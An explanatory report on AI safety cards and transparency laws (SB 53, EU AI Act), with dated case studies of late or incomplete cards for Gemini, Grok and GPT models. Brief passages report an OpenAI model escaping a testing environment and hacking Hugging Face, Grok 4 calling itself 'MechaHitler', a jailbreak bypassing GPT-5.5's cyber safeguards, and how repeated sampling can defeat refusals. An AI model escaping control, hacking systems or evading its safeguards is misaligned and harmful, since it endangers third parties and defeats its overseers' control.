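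The act also requires much less than a reporting standard such as STREAM. It requires only summaries, and only of catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. The summaries therefore need not cover tests for bias or ordinary errors. The act doesn't require an external evaluator either, so a developer that used none need only say so. A developer may also redact some information if it describes and justifies the redaction.

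**Keeping to the framework.** A large frontier developer must comply with its published framework. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It can therefore lawfully weaken a promise, but outsiders will be able to see the change. The act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

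**The penalty.** A large frontier developer that fails to publish a compliant report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only California's Attorney General can sue for it, though customers and campaign groups can complain. Smaller frontier developers must also publish but face no penalty under this provision. Legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and a much smaller share for the largest developers.

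### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act covers all general-purpose models and adds duties for those with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The Act has no revenue threshold. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. Those powers include requests for information, access to models and recalls.

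The act is vague about how a provider should assess and reduce systemic risk, and the Code of Practice fills in the detail. Companies choose whether to sign it. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they have an incentive to sign because regulators will presume that a company following the Code complies with the act. A company that has not signed must still meet the act's requirements but can show in another way that it does. An outsider should therefore check whether the developer has signed before accusing it of breaking the Code.

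In the Code's chapter on safety and security (European Commission, 2025), signatories commit to creating a Model Report for the EU AI Office "before placing a model on the market". This report must contain far more than a Californian one. The company must justify why the risks are acceptable, list foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and describe how it decided to proceed. For each relevant evaluation, it must explain how it ran and scored the tests, how it elicited the model's capabilities, and how the scores compare with any available human results. It must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation.

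Most of this would answer an outsider's questions, but signatories send it to the AI Office. Under the Code's Measure 10.2, they publish a summary only if, and to the extent, necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The lack of a published summary is therefore weak evidence that a company has broken the Code. Article 53 of the act requires a public summary of training content, but this need not include safety results. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* covers further technical documentation, which signatories must keep up to date.

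The Code is more specific than SB 53 about modified models. A signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risks. Further training, access to new tools, or more inference compute (the computation a model uses to answer) could do this. If the signatory made the change deliberately, it must complete the update and a full risk assessment before releasing the changed model. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, unless an exception applies, such as when the model's capabilities have not changed.

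The fines can be much larger than California's. Article 101 of the act allows the Commission to fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million.

### New York, Illinois and Congress

Ziosi notes that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act applies from January 2027, and Illinois' SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. For releases from 2027 onwards, an outsider needs to read the definitions in each act, because similar laws can still differ in their thresholds, deadlines and penalties.

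Congress could still override the state laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the House bill closest to a national standard, the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models above 10²⁶ operations. The version introduced in July 2026 would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on risk transparency. In November one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, released an outline under which more protective state laws would survive. The bill had not become law by the end of that month, so it had not displaced SB 53. A December 2025 executive order also directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, and a successful challenge could affect SB 53.

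### The duties side by side

| Source | Who is covered | Trigger | What the developer owes | Deadline | Penalty and enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (July 2023) | Seven companies at the outset | Significant public release of a model beyond the "current industry frontier" | Public report on safety tests, limitations and societal risks | None stated | None |
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | 20 companies by February 2025 | Developing or deploying frontier AI | Published safety framework; public transparency about how the company applies it | February 2025 for the framework; none for reports on models | None |
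| Developer's own framework | The company that published it | As the framework specifies | As the framework specifies | As the framework specifies | Under SB 53, up to $1 million per violation for large frontier developers; California Attorney General |
| California's SB 53 (January 2026) | Frontier developers: over 10²⁶ operations. Large frontier developers: also over $500 million in annual revenue | Deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | Public transparency report; large developers add summaries on catastrophic risk | Before or at deployment | Up to $1 million per violation, large developers only; California Attorney General |
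| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (enforcement from 2 August 2026) | Providers of general-purpose models; systemic risk presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Placing a model on the EU market; changes that undermine the case for accepting its risks | Public summary of training content; for signatories with systemic-risk models, a Model Report for the AI Office | Before the model or deliberate change goes on the market | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; European Commission |
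| New York's RAISE Act | As the act defines | As the act defines | Similar framework to SB 53 | From January 2027 | As the act sets |
| Illinois' SB 315 | As the act defines | As the act defines | Similar framework to SB 53, with audits | Audits from 2028 | As the act sets |

### An example: a new variant in California and the EU

Suppose a developer had revenue of $3 billion last year and trained its current model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It has signed the Seoul commitments and the EU's Code. On 1 December 2026 it starts selling a "Pro" variant in California and the EU. It made the variant by training the existing model further and increasing the computation used per answer.

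The company is a large frontier developer under SB 53. The variant is a frontier model, since its compute total includes the training of the model underneath. Suppose also that the company's framework counts further training as a substantial modification if it raises the score on any dangerous-capability evaluation, and that one of the scores has risen. By the time the first customer gets access, the company's website must show:

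- the seven basic items for the variant, including its release date
- the four summaries that large developers owe, covering the variant
- the framework itself, in its current form

The company can put the first two in a new system card or add them to the existing one. Before sales begin in the EU, it must complete a risk assessment of the variant and a new or updated Model Report. It also needs current technical documentation and a public summary of the training content. The Seoul commitments add a general promise of transparency but set no deadline.

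The result could be different if the company had only increased the computation per answer, without further training. The variant might then not count as modified under the company's framework, in which case SB 53 would not require a new public report. But the EU's Code lists an increase in inference compute as a possible reason for an update, so the company could still have to send the AI Office a revised report.

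If the company had opened a preview to paying customers on 10 November, the transparency report would have been due that day. Where those customers were might not matter, because SB 53's definition of deployment does not mention location.

If the company had revenue of $400 million and the other facts were unchanged, California would require it to publish only the seven basic items. A web page with the release date, the supported languages and a few lines on intended use could then be a complete transparency report, even without any safety results.

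### Complaints and enforcement so far

The first public allegation of a breach of SB 53 came about a month after the law took effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classified the model as a "high" cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to reach that level. At that level, the framework requires special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

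OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law and that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It did not think the model had that ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the safety report it had published with the model.

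Critics disputed both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the framework did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and had relied on proxy tests and its experts' judgement.

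The weakest part of OpenAI's position is that it clarified the rule in the same document that reported its compliance, which lets a developer choose the reading that suits the model it is about to release. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish any material modification of its framework with a justification, but it does not define when a clarification amounts to a modification, so a court or the Attorney General would have to decide. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

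The complaint was not about a missing card. OpenAI had published one, and part of the argument is about a sentence in it.

The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI for information about cybersecurity incidents involving its models. The investigation began with the hacking of Hugging Face, which OpenAI says one of its models carried out on its own. The announcement does not mention SB 53 or any failure to publish.

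That is probably because the law barely covers such an event. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the hack fell outside it. Developers do not have to publish a transparency report until they deploy a model, and this one had escaped from a controlled testing environment. Most incidents that developers must report involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has since asked the state to extend the law to require monitoring for serious incidents while models are in training or evaluation.

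No regulator appears to have penalised a developer for a missing safety card by the end of November 2026. This does not show that every developer has complied, because the Commission's powers were then less than four months old, SB 53 had been in force for less than a year, and an investigation can stay confidential until it ends.

Employees may be a better source of complaints than outsiders, because they know what the company tested and when. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the Attorney General. From January 2027 the Attorney General must report annually on these disclosures. The annual reports will contain only anonymised and aggregated information, so they may show that employees have complained but not about which developer.

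## Checking whether a card was there on release day

A card is late if it went online after the day people outside the company could first use the model. Both dates can be hard to find because a developer may call its launch a "preview" and date the official release months later, or replace an old card with a new one at the same web address. Journalists and campaigners have sometimes got the dates wrong.

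### How to count the days

1. Find the first day on which someone outside the company could use the model. The launch announcement usually gives it. Release notes for the API and the catalogues of cloud services can show whether some customers got access earlier or later, so note the date for each channel. Leave out organisations that had access only to test the model.
2. Look for the card on the developer's own site. Titles vary, so search for the model's name together with "model card", "system card", "safety" and "transparency report". Cards also move. Google DeepMind, for example, used to host its cards on a separate site.
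3. Read the date on the cover, any revision date and any changelog. Save the file, because the next version may overwrite it.
4. Look for archived copies. The Wayback Machine, a service of the non-profit Internet Archive, keeps dated copies of web pages. The most useful are the last copy of the model's page without a link to the card and the first copy with one.
5. Count the days from first access to the first card, with the day of access as day 0. If a later version added important results, count to that one as well.

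The developer supplies the date on a card's cover, but readers can check it against reports from the time. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, and its first card is dated 16 April, day 22. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, found no card on 9 April, day 15. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, described one on 17 April, day 23. The card therefore went online between day 15 and day 23, which makes the printed date credible.

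Often the evidence gives only a range of dates when the card could have appeared, and it is better to report that range than to pick a day. A gap in the archive doesn't prove the card was missing, because the Wayback Machine copies many pages only occasionally.

A developer's own index of cards can mislead readers about when a card was first published. Google DeepMind's list gives only "updated" dates, and the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro is 27 June 2025, 94 days after the release. Anyone who took that for the original publication date would calculate a delay more than four times as long as the actual one.

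### Releases labelled "experimental", "preview" or "beta"

Developers use these labels to tell customers that a model may change or break. A developer can also use them to say that the model has not really been released yet, which makes the release date appear later.

Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch in April 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no safety report because it was an "experimental" release, according to TIME. She said Google would publish a card at the production launch. The card is dated 16 April, which was before that launch but 22 days after people could first use the model.

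A model that stays experimental might never get a card. Google DeepMind's list has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which, according to a footnote, the company released "as an experimental model only".

The label can even change while the model stays the same. In its April card, Google used the name "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" for the model it had launched in March as "Experimental". In May it released an updated model as "Preview" and went back to calling the March model "Experimental".

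It is safer to judge a release by who could use the model than by a label such as "preview". Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited set of partners, so "preview" was accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro was open to every user of the Gemini app within a week. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which British lawmakers signed, argues that a model anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense". California's SB 53 appears to treat previews similarly.

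If a developer released a model in stages, an outsider should record the first day of restricted access and the first day of open access. The earlier date may be the one that matters legally, but the later date is harder to dispute when publicly accusing a developer of publishing the card late.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

- **25 March 2025 (day 0).** Kavukcuoglu (2025), in *Gemini 2.5*, announces an "experimental version of 2.5 Pro" on Google's blog.
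- **By 31 March (day 6).** Google opens the model to all Gemini users, according to Google's *The latest AI news we announced in March*.
- **2 April (day 8).** A spokesperson tells Fortune that Google tested the model before release and that a report is "forthcoming".
- **3 April (day 9).** Doshi gives the "experimental" explanation.
- **16 April (day 22).** Google publishes the first card.
- **28 April (day 34).** Google adds details of specific safety evaluations, according to TIME.
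- **6 May (day 42).** Google releases an updated model, which Kilpatrick (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, presents as better at coding.
- **9 May (day 45).** Google extends the card to the updated model.
- **29 August (day 157).** PauseAI UK, a campaign group, publishes the lawmakers' letter.

People have described this delay as 22 days, three weeks, a month and more than a month. The dates on Google's own pages show that the first card came after 22 days, so the lawmakers were wrong to write that a minimal card appeared "a month later". TIME wrote that Google published no *detailed* safety information for over a month, which is right if the fuller version appeared on 28 April. The 28 April date comes from TIME's account, because the later version at Google's address is dated 9 May.

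Both counts are useful because the two versions differed so much. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) has seven numbered pages. Its only safety results are five automated scores, each given as a change from Gemini 1.5 Pro. It has no results on dangerous capabilities, for which Google promised a separate report "coming soon". In the fuller, 17-page version, Google concluded that the model had made significant but not yet dangerous progress in areas including hacking. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a technical report on the whole model family, came out after that.

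Google also changed some of the original numbers. In April it reported that the March model broke safety rules less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro, by 3.6 percentage points on text and 4.2 points on images. In the version of 9 May, it changed these figures to 7.0 and 0.8 points. It said that it had improved its tests and that the new figures were not comparable with those in earlier cards. That may well be true, but a reader of the May version alone would not know that the reported improvement on images had shrunk by four-fifths. Google used the same file name for both versions, so the April text survives only in copies elsewhere.

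Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, counted 60 signatories on the day the letter came out, and PauseAI UK's page now lists 63. The signatories accused Google of breaking the promises it made in Seoul. They asked it to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, publish a timetable for future safety reports, and say which outside bodies test each model and when.

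Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had been among the testers. It also told TIME that it had given the institute the model only after 25 March. This delay is more serious than the late card, because the institute's findings came too late to affect the launch.

### Grok 4

- **July 2025.** xAI releases Grok 4.
- **17 July.** Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, finds no card. xAI does not answer her questions about whether one exists.
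- **August.** xAI dates its Grok 4 card to this month.
- **29 August.** TIME reports that xAI has yet to release any safety report for the model.

The last two entries are hard to reconcile. TIME may have missed the card, or xAI may have put it online after the date on its cover. An archived copy of xAI's site from late August could show which. The card certainly existed by April 2026, because xAI referred to it in the card for Grok 4.20.

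Even without an exact launch day, we know the card came at least 15 days after release, because the model was out by 17 July and the card is dated August. If TIME was right, the delay was at least 43 days.

Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of a report "reckless" and a break with practices that other major developers follow. Anthropic benefits when a rival looks careless, but anyone could check whether the card was there. His suggestion that other developers were reliable is less well supported. Google had been late four months earlier, and OpenAI took 22 days to publish a report on its Deep Research tool, according to TIME.

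xAI's silence made this case different from Google's. Google had at least told reporters that a card was on its way. An adviser to xAI said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

### Grok 4.20

- **17 February 2026.** xAI reportedly opens a beta.
- **7 April.** xAI dates its card and notes that the model is already public in its web and mobile apps.
- **14 April.** Google Cloud lists the model as generally available.

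The card came 49 days after the reported start of the beta, but a week before the date on Google Cloud. Google Cloud's date is the wrong starting point because people were already using the model in xAI's own apps, though a company could cite that date to look punctual.

The February date is the weakest part of the case against xAI, because the company does not give it in the card. An outsider would need a dated announcement from xAI or an archived page showing the beta open to the public before alleging a seven-week delay. xAI's wording supports the more modest claim that the model was already public when the company wrote the card, so at best the card and the model appeared on the same day.

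### Grok 4.5

xAI has since started trading as SpaceXAI. It released its next major model together with Cursor, a maker of coding software that SpaceXAI had bought.

- **8 July 2026 (day 0).** Axios' *Scoop* reports the launch. The model is available that day in Cursor, in SpaceXAI's own coding tool and through its developer console.
- **9 July (day 1).** Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, gives this as the date of the public launch and reports that there is no card.
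- **14 July (day 6).** SpaceXAI dates the first version of its card.
- **20 July (day 12).** SpaceXAI dates a revised version.

Axios and Park differ by a day on the release date. Park treats access through Cursor on 8 July as coming before the public launch, but Axios reported that Cursor users on every plan and developers using the console had the model that day. The delay should therefore be counted from 8 July, which makes it six days.

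The transparency report SB 53 requires can be a separate document from the system card, so a late card does not prove that SpaceXAI broke the law. An outsider would have to look for a transparency report from 8 July before making that accusation.

The two versions of SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) show why the first version of a card is worth saving. Both report results on CyberGym, a test in which a model reproduces crashes and builds working attacks on known software flaws. In the first version, dated 14 July, Grok 4.5 leads with 80.4 per cent, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 has 0.0 per cent because it refused every task. In the revised version, SpaceXAI used other developers' published scores, measured without safeguards where it could find them, and Opus 4.8 rose to 78.1 per cent. SpaceXAI also added three models, two of which scored higher than Grok 4.5, so Grok 4.5 fell to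 third place although its own score had not changed.

The revision also seems to have introduced a mistake. It lowered the scores on DeepSearchQA, a test of questions that need several web searches, from 85.3 to 38.4 per cent for Grok 4.5 and from 84.8 to 40.7 per cent for Opus 4.8. The new scores are the same as the two models' scores on the previous page for RelBench, an unrelated test of predictions from databases. SpaceXAI added a note that it had used its own implementation of DeepSearchQA. That might explain lower scores but hardly why both match RelBench, so somebody probably copied the wrong numbers.

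SpaceXAI put the revision date on the cover but did not list the changes at the front, so a reader would have to compare the two files to find them.

### Grok 4.6 and the risk of a false alarm

SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August 2026. By the next day, Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) had reported that this was the company's second release in a row without a card. However, the cover of SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated 12 August.

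Forkast's report is weak evidence. It describes the "continued absence" of a card after Grok 4.5, although that model's card had been out for about four weeks. The site also calls its writers "minds", so its articles may be machine-written. Park's article on Grok 4.5 appeared on the same site, but SpaceXAI's own date supports her main point.

The available evidence does not prove that the Grok 4.6 card was online on 12 August. The version on SpaceXAI's site is a revision dated 17 August. Its changelog lists corrections, so an earlier version existed, but the cover date is the only evidence of when that version appeared. The delay could have been anywhere from zero to five days. An archived copy of the site from 12 or 13 August would show whether the card was online by then, and it might show that Forkast checked a few hours before SpaceXAI uploaded the file.

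An outsider can avoid this kind of mistake by reporting what they checked and when. For example, they could write "SpaceXAI's site had no card for Grok 4.6 at noon on 12 August" rather than "SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 without a card", which might be false if the card appeared that evening. Asking the company and giving it a day to answer also helps.

The revision of 17 August matters too. SpaceXAI corrected its results on four tests:

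- HackerBench, which includes harmful hacking requests
- a test of requests about self-harm
- MASK, which measures whether a model lies under pressure
- "LAB"

The first three are safety tests, so anyone who relied on the launch version had wrong figures for five days. The changelog improves on the Grok 4.5 revision, but it lists the tests without the old and new scores. "LAB" is also ambiguous, because the card includes both a Legal Agent Benchmark, abbreviated LAB, and a biology test called LAB-Bench.

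### When a delay is reasonable

Google justified waiting by saying that an experimental release goes to a limited group, whose feedback helps improve the model before the full launch. That is a fair reason when the group is limited, because the model may change before most customers see it and a few dozen chosen partners can question the developer directly. But it does not apply to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google opened to hundreds of millions of people within a week.

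Late test results are a better excuse for a missing card. Some tests take weeks, and Google had a method for releasing a model before they were complete. It sets alert thresholds well below the capability level it considers dangerous. If a model stays under the alert threshold, Google assumes that models it develops before the next round of tests will stay under the dangerous level. In the May card, Google wrote that its results for Gemini 2.0 had made it confident about Gemini 2.5.

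Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed below the dangerous level, but it reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards. The safety margin worked as intended, but it was smaller than before, and the public could not have known this until at least day 34.

Google may already have had its results, though. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, suggested two explanations for the thin first card: either Google had not finished its safety tests, or it had finished them and was holding back the results until the full release. That card listed Google's tests for severe risks among the work done before release. If that is accurate, the second explanation is more likely, and late results do not excuse the missing detail.

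Critics of such delays reply that the risk begins when people get access. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, who signed the letter, compared Google to a carmaker that asks the public for feedback when the brakes fail. The release of Grok 4 supports their point. Users soon found that the model searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering political questions. When they asked for its surname, it sometimes answered "MechaHitler", which it had picked up from an internet meme. xAI changed the model's instructions only after the public had seen this behaviour.

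A card on release day might not have prevented any of that, since xAI appears to have discovered the problems when everyone else did. A card also doesn't stop anyone from misusing a model. Above all, the developer needs to finish its most important tests before giving people access. Publishing the card on release day lets outsiders see that it has done so, and helps businesses that must decide in the first week whether to build on the model.

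A strict deadline may lead staff to rush the tests or the write-up, which may be why the Grok 4.6 card had four corrections within five days. But a developer can meet the deadline by publishing the results it has, listing the tests still under way, and adding the rest later with a changelog. With even a two-page card of this kind, Gemini users would have known in March 2025 which dangerous-capability tests Google had finished.

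That option makes it hard to justify a delay of several weeks once anyone can sign up to use a model. Grok 4.5's six-day delay is much less serious, but Cursor's customers could already let the model write and run code on their computers during that time.

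## Checking whether the card covers the model released

A card published on release day may not describe the product customers get. The developer may have tested an earlier checkpoint, or left out a stronger variant that it sells alongside the tested one. It may let the model use more tools or computation in the product than in the tests. It may also have decided that its policy didn't require a card for this model.

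The easiest way to check whether a card covers the released model is to list every model name and setting that a customer can choose in the app, the API and the price list, then search the card for each. If a name is missing, the next step is to look elsewhere for a statement that another model's results apply to it.

| Possible mismatch | Where to look | The card covers the product if |
|---|---|---|
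| Another checkpoint | The description of each test; external evaluators' own reports | The developer identifies the tested checkpoint, explains how it differs from the released one, and repeats the most important tests if the difference could matter |
| A missing variant | App menus, API names, price lists | It has results for the strongest variant, or evidence that another variant's results apply |
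| Extra tools or computation | Test settings; the footnotes to the launch announcement | Testers gave the model at least the tools, attempts and reasoning time that a customer can buy |
| A model outside the policy | The safety framework; statements to the press | Not applicable if there is no card. The exemption is sound if a published definition excludes the model and an outsider can check it |

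Small differences between checkpoints are common, and a developer can disclose them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) discloses that SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints that differed slightly from the deployed model. SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the deployed model.

Safeguards can also change between testing and release. The UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that bypassed GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards on every malicious request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards. It reports that the final version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from other red-teaming campaigns, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying that version.

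### GPT-4.1: "not a frontier model"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model was "not a frontier model" and so would not get a separate system card.

GPT-4.1 was an advance on GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model. It scored 21.4 percentage points higher on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand*. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4.1* announcement that paid graders preferred the new model's websites 80 per cent of the time. But a model can beat its predecessor without being at the frontier, and OpenAI released its more advanced reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, in the same month. The spokesperson's description was defensible if "frontier" means the most capable models available. It is less convincing if "frontier" means the most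 capable models as of July 2023, which is one reading of OpenAI's promise to the White House.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, criticised OpenAI for doing too little safety testing and said he "hate[s] the precedent this sets", according to the encyclopedia article *GPT-4.1*. The precedent is bad because a developer that decides for itself which models are "frontier" can exempt almost any model below its flagship.

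The exemption is also based on capability, but a weaker model may behave worse than a more capable one. Two teams, one led by the Oxford researcher Owain Evans and the other at the security start-up SplxAI, independently found evidence that GPT-4.1 could be more misaligned than GPT-4o, meaning more likely to act against its developer's intentions. A company can't rule that out by pointing to a more capable model.

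Some safety scores came out later. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* reported these three, each on a scale where 1 is best:

- 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's refusals), which was worse than GPT-4o-mini and o3
- 0.96 on jailbreaks written by people
- 0.71 on following the system's instructions when a user's instructions conflict with them

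VentureBeat took the 0.96 as a sign of stronger safety in typical use. The 0.23 is more relevant to deliberate misuse, because an attacker can choose whichever method works. None of the three scores measures whether the model could help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

OpenAI could reasonably have argued that GPT-4.1 needed fewer dangerous-capability tests than o3. A page or two would have been enough, with scores showing that GPT-4.1 was weaker in each area of severe risk, and the same document could have included the jailbreak results. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, customers could still use GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT until February 2026, ten months after its release, and the company made no change to the API at that point.

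### GPT-5.4 Pro: a card for its sibling

On 5 March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) is dated the same day but covers only GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI sold Pro separately. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 doubles down on safety as competition heats up* lists it under its own API name, gpt-5.4-pro, and as part of the Pro and Enterprise plans.

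*The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong by Parv Mahajan and a co-author, drew attention to the gap. ("SOTA" stands for "state of the art".) They found it by accident while evaluating another model, when they ran LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks, on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking, which cost them $6,000. They noticed "quite a high uplift". On the part of the test about scientific figures, Pro scored 78.3 per cent without tools, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6 with tools. When they looked for an official result to compare with theirs, they found that GPT-5.2 Pro had no card either.

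For GPT-5.4 Pro, they collected the developers' published scores on general capabilities:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.4 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 94.4% | 94.3% | 91.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions), without tools | 42.7% | 44.4% | 40.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 58.7% | 51.4% | 53.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 83.3% | 77.1% | 68.8% |
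| BrowseComp (difficult web searches) | 89.3% | 85.9% | 84.0% |

From these scores, Mahajan and the co-author expected Pro to lead on biology tests too, including SecureBio's virology test. They also thought it was probably the best model for running cyberattacks. Outside tests gave some support to the view that Pro was stronger overall. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.4 Thinking challenge Google’s Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* reports that Pro led on several tests of coding and office work but trailed slightly on others.

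This evidence is weaker than it looks. The table compares Pro with other companies' models, so it doesn't show how far Pro exceeded GPT-5.4 Thinking, the model in the card. The only direct comparison of sibling models came from the accidental run, which involved the previous generation. The claims about virology and cyberattacks are predictions from other tests. The authors considered it "highly unlikely" that Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's filters would still apply to it. They objected that nobody outside the company could check.

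After readers commented, the authors added a prominent correction. The gap went back at least to o3-pro, a variant of o3, and others had noticed it at the time. The authors also accepted that Pro was probably the Thinking model with scaffolding, software around a model that can, for example, run it several times and choose the best answer.

The comments on the LessWrong post include OpenAI's original explanation that o3-pro "uses the same underlying model as o3" and that the o3 card therefore had the full safety details. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had objected that the term "system card" exists because the model isn't the only thing that matters. He wrote that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment, it should say so. Mowshowitz wanted to see o3-pro's own results in the charts.

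OpenAI does not appear to have replied in the comments, but it had already described the standard model's results as "strong proxies" for the Pro version in its GPT-5 card. It did not repeat most of the tests on Pro, except those on biology, where the standard model was close to a threshold and extra computation might make a difference. The missing documentation therefore varied from one Pro release to the next.

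### Independent tests in the first days

Mahajan and a co-author proposed that an existing organisation assign one to three people to test every major model released without a substantial card. The team would prepare a set of existing tests in advance, run them as soon as the public had access to the model, and publish a report. The first version might include only two biology tests, a cyber test and Petri, a tool that tests for misaligned behaviour. They considered cost the main obstacle, which is plausible given that one of their own mistakes cost $6,000.

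The proposal would produce evidence within days, but an outside team would test a model that refuses dangerous questions. Refusals limited SecureBio's work on GPT-5.5 even though OpenAI had switched off the model's biological-risk filters. A low score from the public version would therefore be weak evidence of safety, though a high score would show that anyone with an account could get the same help.

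### When a variant can inherit its sibling's results

The case for inheritance is fairly strong when two products share the same trained parameters, because the variant contains no knowledge that the standard model lacks. If the developer has shown that the standard model is safe even when a skilled attacker runs it many times and picks the best answer, then selling a product that does the same thing adds little risk. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggested that this was OpenAI's reasoning.

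The argument depends on how hard the developer tried to get the standard model to succeed in its tests. Suppose the developer will add stronger safeguards if a model solves at least 65 of 100 laboratory problems. The standard model solves 40 of them every time, another 40 on 30 per cent of attempts, and the last 20 never. Its average score is 40 + (0.3 × 40), or 52, well below the threshold.

Now the developer sells a "Pro" variant that makes eight attempts at each problem and submits one. For each of the 40 problems in the middle, the chance that at least one attempt is right is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94 per cent, so about 38 of them will have a right answer among the eight. If the variant picks the right answer four times in five, it solves 30 of those problems and scores 70 in total, which crosses the threshold without any further training.

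Nobody could have calculated the variant's score of 70 from the standard model's average of 52. If the standard model had a 52 per cent chance of solving each problem, the same variant would score about 80. If the variant chose among its attempts at random, it would score 52. The developer has to run the test on the variant or, at a minimum, publish the share of problems that the standard model solves at least once in eight attempts. That share, 78 per cent here, is the ceiling for any product that picks one of the eight answers.

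A model's success rate can be much higher with several attempts than with one. On expert-level cyber tasks, the UK AI Security Institute measured a success rate of 66.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 with one attempt and 90.5 per cent with five. More time also raises the success rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* announcement (2026) reports that the model turned known software flaws into working attacks 24.9 per cent of the time with a two-hour limit and 33.7 per cent with six hours.

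Refusals may not carry over to the variant either. If a model refuses a harmful request on 90 per cent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it refuses on all eight is 43 per cent. If it complies on even one, a variant that favours the fullest answer might submit that one. Attempts at the same request probably tend to have the same outcome, which would make the effect smaller, but a developer can measure it by running its refusal tests on the variant.

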